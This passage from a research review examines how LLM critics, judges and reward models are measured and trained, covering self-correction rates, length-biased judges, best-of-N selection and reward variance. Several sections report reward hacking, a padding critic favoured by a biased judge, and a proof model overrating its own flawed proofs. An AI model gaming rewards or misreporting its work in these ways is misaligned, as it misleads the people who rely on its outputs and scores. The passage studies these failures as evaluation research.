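The starting point matters as much as the critic. With the same probabilities of 0.95 and 0.15, an actor that starts at 90% falls to 87% in one round. This offers one explanation for Chen's finding that an actor scoring 90.2% alone did worse with a slightly stronger critic. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, provides a clear pair of cases, in which models reconsidered their own answers with no outside help:

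| | Right at the start | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics** | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| **Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions** | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The two models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers. Only the smaller model improved overall, because it had far more wrong answers to correct. It also overturned almost a fifth of its correct answers, which the overall gain doesn't show but which would matter to a user who had relied on one of them.

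*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation to predict accuracy over five rounds from measurements taken in the first. The predictions were close across eight models and eight sets of tasks, and accuracy settled at the same level from different starting points. The prompt only asked the question again, so a rise that levels off over several rounds is not evidence of good criticism. The paper also tests the case in which a perfect judge protects every correct answer. The probability of keeping a correct answer is then 1, and accuracy climbs towards 100% as long as the actor sometimes repairs a mistake. In that case an accurate verdict is enough, without any advice on how to fix the answer.

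The equation assumes that the two probabilities stay the same from round to round, but the results of Xie and colleagues suggest that they do not always. On CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, their actor solved 7.88% at the first attempt. After one round with their trained critic, 4.73% of all the programs had gone from wrong to right and 0.85% from right to wrong, raising accuracy to 11.76%. This implies that the actor repaired about 5% of its wrong programs and kept about 89% of its right ones. At those rates, accuracy would have reached about 15.0% after two rounds, 17.8% after three and 22.0% after five, but the measured figures were 14.18%, 15.15% and 16.24%.

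This is probably because the easiest repairs happen first, which leaves harder problems for later rounds. The system also stops revising once the critic labels a program correct, so a wrong program with that label never gets fixed. Improvement after one round is therefore weak evidence of how much ten rounds would help.

### The criterion problem

All of these calculations require somebody to know which answers are right. The outside measure of success used to check a test or a judge is called its criterion. In mathematics, the criterion can be an answer key. Essays, summaries and advice usually have no key, so researchers use another model to judge which version is better. The critic's measured usefulness then depends on that model's accuracy.

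Suppose a critic asks for more detail on every answer, and an actor revises 100 answers in response. Of these, 20 improve, 50 have the same content in more words, and 30 get worse because the added material contains mistakes. One judge ignores length. Another prefers the longer answer whenever the content is equally good, and half the time when the longer answer is worse. A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, as before.

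| Effect of the revision | Number of answers | Credit from the judge that ignores length | Credit from the judge that likes length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Better** | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Same content, more words** | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| **Worse** | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | 100 | 45 | 85 |

The first judge puts the critic's utility at 0.45, meaning its advice does slight harm on balance, and the second puts it at 0.85. Suppose a better critic points out real errors, and 40 of the 100 answers improve without getting longer while the other 60 come out no different. Counting each unchanged answer as half, its utility is (40 + 30)/100 = 0.70 with either judge. The judge biased towards length therefore ranks the padding critic first. If 0.85 and 0.70 were the utilities of two critiques of the same answer, RCO's training target would favour the request for padding by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5.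 More comparisons would not correct this, because the bias towards length is a consistent error.

RCO has some protection against this, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the revisions in training and GPT-4 judged them in the final test. A critic that learned to exploit a weakness peculiar to Qwen would gain nothing from it with GPT-4. But if both models overrate long answers, the final test would repeat the error.

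Another experiment trained the same critic with six different judges, and GPT-4 scored the results. Five of the judges, whose accuracy on RewardBench ranged from 69.7% to 90.1%, produced critics with utilities between 82.6 and 84.7. The sixth, with 54.2% accuracy, produced a critic with a utility of 77.5. Training with GPT-4o gave the highest score, as one would expect if OpenAI's models share preferences, but its lead over Qwen was only 0.4 points, so there is little evidence of favouritism between related models. The experiment cannot detect a preference that all the judges share, because GPT-4 scored every result.

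The more recent *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) has less separation between training and evaluation. GPT-5 wrote the scores, reasons, suggestions and revised answers used to train the critic, then graded the finished critic's revisions, rating 73.17% as improved and 6.72% as worse. Human raters, who didn't know which version they were looking at, assessed the marking criteria but not the revised answers. GPT-5 also graded each revision on one criterion at a time, so a revision could count as improved for its clarity even if its final answer had become wrong. Some of the questions came from GSM8K, which has an answer key that could have been used to check the final answers.

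### Where the checking can stop

Using a model to judge whether a critique led to a better revision creates a regress. To trust the critic's measured usefulness, people must trust the judge that compared the revisions. They could test the judge's accuracy against trusted labels, but the point of measuring usefulness was to avoid needing such labels. They could instead test whether the judge is useful, but that requires another judge to assess whether using the first one improved anything. Using two judges to validate each other does not solve the problem, since both may have the same fault.

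Kim and colleagues give the final judge a more specific task. The judge reads the question, the original answer, the critique and the revision together, and assesses whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the actor followed the advice and whether that aspect of the answer improved. This should catch revisions that improved for unrelated reasons, but the padding critic would still go undetected if the judge regards a short answer as a real weakness.

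An answer key stops the regress because people established its answers without relying on the judge. But keys exist mainly for tasks where people could also have checked the critic's verdicts, and a revision can reach the key's answer through faulty reasoning.

Executed tests work in a similar way for programs, since the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment. But tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to test, which is a form of construct underrepresentation. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the critic trained by Xie and colleagues raised the share of programs that passed from 30.54% to 33.21%. The share that ran out of time also rose, from 10.54% to 16.61%, which Xie and colleagues attribute to more comprehensive solutions that take longer to run. Someone who cares about speed as well as correctness might not consider this an improvement.

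Human raters can judge work that has no answer key or tests, and not telling them which critic was involved prevents them from favouring a particular system. But they can still see how long an answer is, and people can be impressed by length too. They also have to be able to recognise the better answer, which few people can do for a specialised proof.

Using several judges helps when their mistakes are independent. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If all three fail on the same 20% of cases, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, and its wrong verdicts look more reliable because they are unanimous. Judges from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text, so their mistakes are not necessarily independent.

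People can test directly whether the judges share a preference for longer answers by padding some answers without changing their content and seeing whether the verdicts change. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with other harmless edits. People can also check the judges against answer keys or expert opinion where these exist. For the remaining cases, they have to assume that the judges are about as reliable as on the cases they could check, which are usually easier.

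## Accurate judges that give poor results in use

A judge that writes no critique can help an actor only through its scores, in selection or in training. Choosing the most accurate judge works fairly well for selection, provided that the accuracy test uses the choices the judge will have to make. It is less reliable for training, which depends on how far apart the scores are as well as their order.

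### Ranking answers to the same question

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, a figure that often persuades developers to trust a judge. Landesberg then kept the answer with the highest score for each prompt and calculated the judge's recovery, the share of the possible improvement that it captured:

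recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) ÷ (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

GPT-5's recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, and random picks would have found it for 25%.

The correlation is misleading because it pools all the prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and a judge that detects this difference will agree with the labels overall. Selection only ever compares answers to the same prompt. In this invented example, a judge scores three answers to each of three questions:

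| Question | True quality of A, B, C | Judge's scores for A, B, C | Judge's pick | True quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 95, 90, 85 | 90, 90, 90 | Any, at random | 90 on average |
| **Medium** | 65, 60, 55 | 60, 65, 60 | B | 60 |
| **Hard** | 35, 30, 25 | 35, 30, 30 | A | 35 |

Across all nine answers, the judge's scores correlate at 0.99 with true quality. But its picks add up to 185, compared with an average of 180 for random picks and 195 for the best answers, so its recovery is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Subtracting each question's average leaves only the differences between answers to the same question, and the correlation for those differences is 0.35.

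The same subtraction lowered GPT-5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference labels and 74% of the variation in the judge's scores. GPT-5 also used only about 20 of the values between 0 and 100, and when two answers to the same prompt were compared, it gave them identical scores 67% of the time. When answers tie for the top score, the system has to pick one of them at random.

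Easy comparisons can hide a judge's weakness at telling similar answers apart. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer for each prompt, the correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge had not improved at this.

Errors in the reference labels may explain part of the low 21.0% recovery. Similar answers differ only slightly in quality, so even small errors could make a good ranking look bad. But recovery was still only 30% when Landesberg tested selection on 512 mathematics problems, where each answer is either right or wrong.

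Five other judges scored answers to a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. It still ranked the five judges in the same order as their recovery, while the within-prompt correlation reversed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Five judges are too few to settle which measure ranks judges better. On these figures, the overall correlation is a fair guide to which judge to choose, but it poorly predicts how much that judge will help.

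### Comparing two answers directly

One way to reduce ties is to show the judge two answers together and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 had given both answers the same score when judging them separately, although the labels favoured one. When it compared these answers directly, it nearly always chose one, and it was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore tell many of these answers apart even though it had scored them equally.

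The 61.2% comes from choosing between two answers, which is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. In a stricter test, judges compared every pair among four answers, and recovery was lower than when they scored each answer separately. It was 12.3% rather than 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini (100 prompts), and 68.6% rather than 79.8% for GPT-5 (40 prompts). These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from the 21.0% in the main experiment that neither number should be taken as typical. Still, a method that works for choosing between two answers may not work for choosing the best of four.

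A benchmark can instead copy the task the judge will be used for. In most questions in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the judge must find the one correct response among four. To test whether scores on the benchmark predict how well a judge selects answers, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the chosen answers. Accuracy of this kind predicts selection performance well, at least for deciding which reward model to use.

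### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

A judge that ranks every pair of outputs correctly always gives its highest score to the best one, so no other judge can beat it at best-of-N selection. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They also prove that the guarantee does not extend to training, where another judge can give better results.

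Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, but the size of the adjustment usually depends on how far each output's reward is from the average for that prompt. Suppose two reward models score the same three outputs. One gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. If that order is correct, both models rank the outputs with 100% accuracy, but the second provides almost no training signal.

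Razin and colleagues measure this separation by reward variance, the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean, taken over the outputs the actor is likely to write. In the example, it is about 0.107 for the first model and 0.000067 for the second, which is 1,600 times smaller. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

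With everything else equal, a 1,600-fold drop in variance makes this minimum about 12 times longer. Actual training could take longer still.

Multiplying the second model's rewards by 40 would make the two models equal in this example. Developers often put reward models on a common scale, but a rescaled model might still give nearly the same reward to everything the actor writes, because most of its range covers the difference between brilliant answers and gibberish.

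To test the theory, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models on a common scale. Because human ratings would have been expensive, the team treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth. One of the reward models used in training was a copy of this "true" scorer with its scores squeezed together but their order unchanged, so it was 100% accurate, with a variance of 0.111. Five others were between 58.7% and 66.0% accurate on Pythia's own outputs, with variances from 0.314 to 0.630.

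The squeezed model raised the actor's true score much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the imperfect models worked better than the true scores, which had a variance of only 0.256. After one pass, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the actor's outputs. Its correlation was highest, at 0.94, with the average of variance and an overall accuracy measure. The negative correlation for accuracy is due in large part to the experiment's design, which deliberately included perfectly accurate scorers with low variance.

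Accuracy matters more as training goes on. With an imperfect reward model, the true score stopped rising sooner and sometimes began to fall, because the actor learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. More accurate reward models are usually less prone to this problem, known as reward hacking.

### The best teacher depends on the learner

Since reward variance depends on what the actor is likely to write, the same reward model can train one actor well and another badly. Suppose a reward model gives a high reward to one excellent kind of proof and the same low reward to everything else. An actor that sometimes writes such proofs will quickly learn to write more of them, but one that almost never does will keep getting the same low reward, which gives it nothing to learn from.

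Razin and colleagues trained several small actors with four public reward models, and the best reward model varied by actor. The reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every actor and produced the largest rise in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, so the true score did not rise as much. High variance makes an actor learn faster from a reward model, including from its errors.

Malik and colleagues found a similar dependence when they used 17 reward models to train one actor, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which initially averaged 54.1 over nine sets of tasks. Reward models near the bottom of the benchmark gave weaker results, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced actors at roughly the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on the same preference data. For each reward model, the team reported the best result from any stage of training and several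 settings. This would hide a run that improved and later collapsed, so the differences between reward models may be larger than reported.

The levelling off applied only when the reward model suited the actor. Results were much worse when the two were built from different versions of the underlying model, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score. Results also fell when the two were trained on different prompts. The team concludes that a good accuracy score is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of training, and recommends copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

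### Two equally accurate judges with opposite results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most dramatic difference. It trained copies of one actor, Qwen3-8B, with either RRM-32B, a specialised judge, or Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model. Both judges explain their choices before making them, and their accuracy was almost equal on three benchmarks. The actor trained with Qwen3-14B improved from an average of 53.9 to 59.1 on tests of mathematics, science, coding and conversation. With RRM-32B the reward kept rising too, but the actor's performance on those tests collapsed.

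The team then used Gemini 3 Pro to assess the judges' rationales. The model wrote a reference explanation for each correct choice, using human comments where they existed, and checked whether the judge had named the same decisive reasons. This check is similar to the rationale consistency score described earlier, but its result is pass or fail.

| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
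| **RRM-32B: accuracy** | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| **Qwen3-14B: accuracy** | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |
| **RRM-32B: right choices that failed the rationale check** | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| **Qwen3-14B: right choices that failed the rationale check** | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |

The rationale check clearly separated the two judges, but the team ran it to explain a collapse they had already seen, so other explanations remain possible. For example, Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the actor, and the RewardBench 2 experiments suggest that such a match can help.

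Lai and colleagues also compared a larger group of judges. How often a judge both made the right choice and passed the rationale check had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained actor's performance, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. For the other six judges, the correlations calculated from the paper's final results are 0.81 to 0.92 for the combined measure and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Accuracy was therefore a reasonable guide within this small group, but it did not predict the collapse, which is what a developer would most want to know about.

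Better evidence comes from judges the team trained from the same model and data. It rewarded one version for every correct choice and the other only for correct choices that also passed a rationale check. On HelpSteer3, the two 8-billion-parameter versions were almost equally accurate, at 72.9% and 73.1%. Actors trained with the ordinary judge averaged 57.6, while those trained with the rationale-checked judge averaged 59.7. The gap was similar for the 14-billion-parameter versions, at 59.4 and 61.7.

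Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and did the marking. Unsurprisingly, its own rationales had the lowest failure rate of any model, 5.6% on HelpSteer3. Human annotators checked 53 of its marking decisions about Qwen3-14B and mostly agreed. The marking seems good enough to compare judges, but like rationale consistency, it can penalise valid reasons that the reference leaves out.

### Finer scores and lower measured accuracy

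Zhang, Li and colleagues (*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, 2026) kept the judge fixed and changed how it gave its verdicts. They used open-ended questions in medicine and science, each with a rubric (a weighted list of things a good answer should or shouldn't do). The judge checked an answer against each item, and the weighted total became the reward. They trained two small actors with each of two judges and tested the trained actors on four sets of questions, making 16 comparisons for each change. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the final answers.

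One change was to replace true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. To measure accuracy, the team compared the verdicts with those of three stronger models. Accuracy and training results moved in opposite directions:

| Judge | Settings in which ratings were more accurate | Training comparisons that ratings won |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct** | 3 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 0 of 4 | 7 of 8 |

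Ties between rewards help explain the stronger judge's results. The actor wrote eight answers to each question and learned from the differences between their rewards. With four equally weighted items, ratings allow 41 possible rewards, but true/false verdicts allow only five, so some of the eight answers must tie. Ratings reduced ties with both judges, but they helped consistently only when the more capable judge gave them.

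The apparent loss of accuracy may be partly due to how accuracy was scored. A true/false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating loses 0.1 for every point it differs from the stronger models' average. A judge that gives 7 when the stronger models average 9 loses 0.2, even if all of them would have answered "true". Many of the differences in training results were also smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

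With the other changes, the more accurate option was usually also the more useful one for training. Asking for the verdict before the critique gave the best training results in 12 of the 16 comparisons and the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. The benefit was clearest for the weaker judge, perhaps because a mistaken critique can lead it to a mistaken verdict. Checking all the rubric items at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and gave better training results in only six of 16 comparisons.

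Zhang and colleagues also used judges without training the actor. Picking the best of four answers raised the average score by 7.8 points over a single answer, and picking the best of 40 raised it by 17.2. One round of advice and revision raised scores in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. In beam search, the judge scored unfinished answers and the actor continued only the most promising. Larger searches always did better than smaller ones, but on science questions Llama-3.1-8B scored lower with search (40.5 to 54.8) than without it (55.1).

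The judges in these tests could see the final grader's rubric. The gains therefore show how well a judge can guide an actor when somebody has already written down what a good answer contains, and they may not carry over to problems where nobody can write such a list. The team concludes that developers should evaluate judges on both the quality of their verdicts and the results of using them.

### Forecasting what an actor will learn

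Testing a reward model by its results usually means paying for a training run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, describe a way to predict some of the results beforehand. Developers often edit a reward model to correct a bias, such as a preference for long answers with many headings. The team collects answers from the current actor, scores them with the old and new reward models, and calculates

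expected change in a feature ≈ κ × average covariance, within each prompt, between the feature and the change in reward

Here κ is a constant that reflects how far training moves the actor. Suppose four answers to a prompt are 100, 200, 300 and 400 words long, and the new reward model scores them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 higher than the old one did. The covariance is positive, so the actor should start writing longer answers. If all four scores rise by 0.3 instead, the covariance is zero and the length should stay the same. As in selection, only differences between answers to the same prompt matter.

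The team made eight edits that changed how much a reward model valued headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before training, it fixed its forecasts, which it made from six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter actor. Answers grew out of control under two of the edits, which the team excluded under a rule set in advance. For the other six edits, it correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes on which the forecasts for the six versions agreed. The forecasts also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, lists and length. They explained 66% when the team replaced the reward model with one of three real upgrades and reused the constant from the earlier runs.

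Quality was harder to predict. The team tried to forecast the gap between the original reward model's scores and those of two stronger judges. This gap widens when an actor learns to score higher on the reward model without improving. After 20 to 30 steps of training, the forecast ranked the six edits almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.94). By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the edits forecast to be best tended to be the worst. The observed ranking had also reversed, so a developer who relied on a short trial run would have made the same mistake. The three real upgrades kept their order, but three is a small sample, and all the runs used one small actor.

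Forecasting quality requires trusted labels, in this case scores from stronger judges, but forecasting length or formatting does not, because a program can count words and headings.

### What a better accuracy test could catch

Several of these failures come from how the judges were measured. Landesberg's judge looked good because the usual correlation gave it credit for recognising easy prompts, and a test on similar answers to the same prompt would have exposed the weakness. Lai and colleagues found a warning sign in RRM-32B's rationales that its verdicts didn't show. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) test judges of personal preferences on pairs of answers that are both generally good, but only one of which meets a particular user's criteria. They report that its scores predict selection and training results better than earlier personalised benchmarks do. All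 these improvements still test accuracy, because they compare a judge with something people trust.

Tests based only on ranking can't detect differences in reward variance. The two reward models that gave 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 would get the same mark, because they rank the outputs identically. A test can also examine the gaps between scores, as one part of RewardBench 2 does by checking that the scores of right answers are further from those of wrong answers than from each other. But training on even a perfect copy of the true scores can be slow, as training on the true scores was at first in the Pythia experiment. How slow it is depends on the actor, so no measure of agreement with the true scores can predict it without taking the actor into account.

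How quickly a model (the actor) improves when trained with a judge is weak evidence of whether the judge's verdicts are right. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified actor, that a reward model can get almost every ranking wrong and still improve the actor quickly, as long as it gives one good output a much higher reward than all others and the actor already produces that output often enough.

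## Training critics for accuracy, for outcomes and for both

Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so training critics on a test shows what behaviour that test selects for. Researchers have rewarded critics for correct verdicts, for the quality of the answers an actor writes after reading their critiques, and for both. Combining the two rewards usually works best, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

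### Rewarding correct verdicts

*RefCritic* began with the simplest way to train for accuracy, imitating good examples. The team had a larger model critique solutions to mathematics problems, filtered out critiques with wrong verdicts, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the remaining 10,000 or so. The team then tested the critic on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 hard problems. The critic's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the actor's success rate after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%, compared with 14.4% without a critic.

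The team found that the fine-tuned critic often reached correct verdicts through shallow or faulty reasoning. Its advice tended to point to an error without explaining how to fix it, or restated the problem. The accuracy figure may also overstate the critic's ability. The actor was wrong about 86% of the time, so if the test kept the actor's mix of right and wrong answers, a critic that rejected everything would have scored about 86%.

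Reinforcement learning with the same standard worked better than imitation. The critic wrote eight critiques of each solution, each earning 1 if its verdict was correct and 0 if not. With this reward alone, the success rate after revision reached 18.5%. Unlike imitation, which teaches a critic to write like its examples, reinforcement learning favours any way of checking that leads to correct verdicts. Over the whole of this training, the critic's output grew from about 500 tokens (short pieces of text) to 3,500, so it was probably checking more thoroughly. Correct verdicts also help directly in this test, because the actor revises only the answers that the critic rejects.

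Rewarding a verifier for its verdicts still leaves its reasons unchecked, as Shao and colleagues found with their proof verifier. Much stronger models have the same weakness. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 888 proofs that experts had already marked. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its account of the errors also had to match the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had wrong or incomplete reasons. Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier with a reward for matching the experts' analysis, and its verdicts were better than GPT-5.5's on a separate set of proofs. But it also accepts a proof only if the proof passes eight separate checks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

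### Rewarding only the actor's answers

Xi and colleagues tried three rewards that ignore the critic's verdict. They trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and kept the actor fixed. Let a be 1 if the actor's first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let b be the same for the revised answer. The rewards are:

- **Final answer:** b
- **Improvement:** b − a
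- **Correction:** 1 if a = 0 and b = 1; 0.2 if a = 1 and b = 1; 0 if b = 0

An invented example shows how each formula can produce a bias. Suppose the actor gets 60 of 100 answers right. If the critic approves everything, the actor changes nothing. If the critic objects to everything, the actor makes 12 of its right answers wrong and corrects 10 of its wrong ones, which leaves 58 right.

| Total reward | Critic approves everything | Critic objects to everything |
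|---|---|---|
| **Final answer** | 60 | 58 |
| **Improvement** | 0 | −2 |
| **Correction** | 12 | 19.6 |

The final-answer and improvement rewards favour approval here, because keeping a right answer counts as much as repairing a wrong one and is much easier. For any given first answer, these two rewards differ only by a constant that the critic cannot change, so they favour the same critiques. The correction reward gives 1 for a repair and subtracts only 0.2 for a spoiled answer, so it favours objecting even though the objections leave the actor with fewer right answers.

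Xi and colleagues saw both tendencies in real critics, in less extreme form. With the final-answer and improvement rewards, the critic became too cautious. The actor spoiled fewer right answers but hardly got better at repairing wrong ones. With the correction reward, the critic became too aggressive, so the actor repaired more wrong answers but continued to spoil right ones. Under each of the three rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

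Overall accuracy can hide this trade-off. In a later comparison on MATH, the outcome-only method of Xie and colleagues raised a critic's overall accuracy from 66.5% to 69.3%. RCO, which also based its rewards only on the revisions, made its critics more accurate too. Outcome rewards therefore don't always reduce accuracy, but they don't directly prevent a critic from becoming lopsided.

On a harder test, critics trained by two outcome-only methods probably approved nearly every answer. The test used a 72-billion-parameter actor on TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. The actor's first answers were right 21.4% of the time, so a critic that approved everything would be 21.4% accurate. The two trained critics were 21.4% and 21.1% accurate. Before reinforcement learning, the critic was only 23.0% accurate, which suggests that it already approved nearly everything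 and that the outcome rewards failed to correct this.

### Accuracy first, then both

Xi and colleagues' Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages. The first stage rewards only correct verdicts. The second uses the final-answer reward plus a smaller reward for a correct verdict, and penalizes the critic for moving too far from its first-stage version. The results below are for a 3-billion-parameter critic and actor on MATH.

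| Critic's training | Verdicts correct | Answers right after revision |
|---|---|---|
| **No critic** | – | 36.9% |
| **Before reinforcement learning** | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| **Accuracy only** | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| **Outcomes only (Xie and colleagues' method)** | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| **Accuracy, then outcomes only** | 77.7% | 47.3% |
| **Both from the start** | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| **Accuracy, then both** | 82.8% | 48.6% |

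Critics trained only for accuracy and critics trained only for outcomes were almost equally useful, although their accuracy differed by more than nine points. Combining the two rewards gave the best results for both accuracy and usefulness. With 7-billion-parameter models, the full method raised the actor's score on MATH from 45.7% to 58.4%.

Some of the differences between versions are too small to trust. On AQuA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, the score fell from 56.7% to 53.9% when the improvement reward replaced the final-answer reward in the second stage. Those rewards favour the same critiques, so this 2.8-point gap may be mostly chance, and several gaps in the table are no larger. The amount of training also matters, since repeating both stages raised the MATH score from 48.6% to 51.0%.

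Xi and colleagues also tested the critics' advice separately from their verdicts by using an answer key to decide which answers were wrong. Their critic still performed best, so better verdicts alone did not explain its advantage. Learning to judge answers correctly seems to have improved its advice.

### When RefCritic pays for a good revision

*RefCritic* also trained for accuracy first and then added an outcome reward. Its combined formula is

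reward = V + λ × S

Here V is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, S is the share of eight revisions that reach the right answer, and λ is the weight of the outcome reward, set to 1 in the second stage. S counts only when the first answer was wrong and the critic said so. In that case, if two of the eight revisions are right, the critique earns 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

Without this condition, a critic could earn the outcome reward for bad critiques. When the first answer is right, many revisions will be right too, even after a false objection. When the critic approves a wrong answer and the actor fixes it anyway, the critic would be rewarded despite missing the error. The condition also matches how the team uses the critic, since the actor revises only rejected answers.

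The condition does not require the flaw named in the critique to exist. It also favors rejection, because a correct rejection can earn up to 2 and a correct approval only 1. If half the revisions of a wrong answer succeed, rejection has the higher expected reward whenever the answer is more than 40% likely to be wrong.

Adding the outcome reward raised the success rate on AIME 2025 from 18.5% to 21.2%. But the same amount of further training on accuracy alone raised it to 19.6%, so the outcome reward added only 1.6 points. The equivalent gains were 1.3 points on AIME 2024 and 2.1 on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems. On each test, training on accuracy alone produced at least three quarters of the total improvement over the untrained critic. Controls like this matter because some models improve even when their training rewards are random.

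The results for a stronger base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, were mixed. Adding the outcome reward raised its score on AIME 2025 from 55.1% to 56.3%, but the score fell from 73.5% to 72.8% on AIME 2024 and from 80.4% to 80.3% on OlympiadBench. The team did not run the equal-training control for this model, so the gain on AIME 2025 may have come from the extra training.

### The same comparison outside mathematics

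In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the rewards on web programming. A single 9-billion-parameter model wrote a page, criticised it and revised it. Automated browser tests checked whether the buttons, forms and other features worked. The critic saw the code but not the test results.

The accuracy reward is the share of failed requirements that the critic identifies plus the share of working ones that it recognises, minus 1. If a page has both kinds, a critic that approves everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and one that rejects everything also scores 0. The outcome reward is the average rise in the browser score over three revisions. The table gives scores out of 100 on two benchmarks.

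| Critic's reward | WebRise, first page | WebRise, revised | WebGen-Bench, first page | WebGen-Bench, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 36.9 | 40.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| **Outcomes** | 34.3 | 38.0 | 22.7 | 34.6 |
| **Both from the start** | 37.3 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 33.2 |
| **Accuracy, then both** | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

Training for accuracy first and then for both produced the best finished pages, but revising the first page added only 2.4 points on WebRise and 4.7 on WebGen-Bench, compared with 3.7 and 11.9 under the outcome reward alone. These larger gains don't prove that the outcome-only critic was better, because poor first pages leave more to fix. One model did all three jobs, so the critic's reward also affected how well it wrote the first page. The experiment therefore supports the staged reward as a way to train the whole system, but is weaker evidence about which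 reward makes the best critic.

For writing tasks, which have no answer key or browser tests, Kim and colleagues took every reward from an AI judge. Rewarding critiques that the judge rated highly on their own led to revisions that scored 1.90 points above the original answers on a 100-point scale. The gain was 2.11 points when they rewarded better revisions and 2.78 with their combined reward, which considers the critique and the revision together. The three rewards rank in the same order as in the mathematics results, although a high rating for a critique is a looser standard than a verdict that matches an answer key.

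Shao and colleagues used a combined reward in a much larger system. Their proof-writing model had tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore had it assess each proof it wrote, and weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the quality of the assessment at 0.24. With a fatally flawed proof, the model can still receive 0.24 if its assessment describes the flaws accurately, but it receives nothing if it rates the proof as complete.

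### Learning from authors' replies

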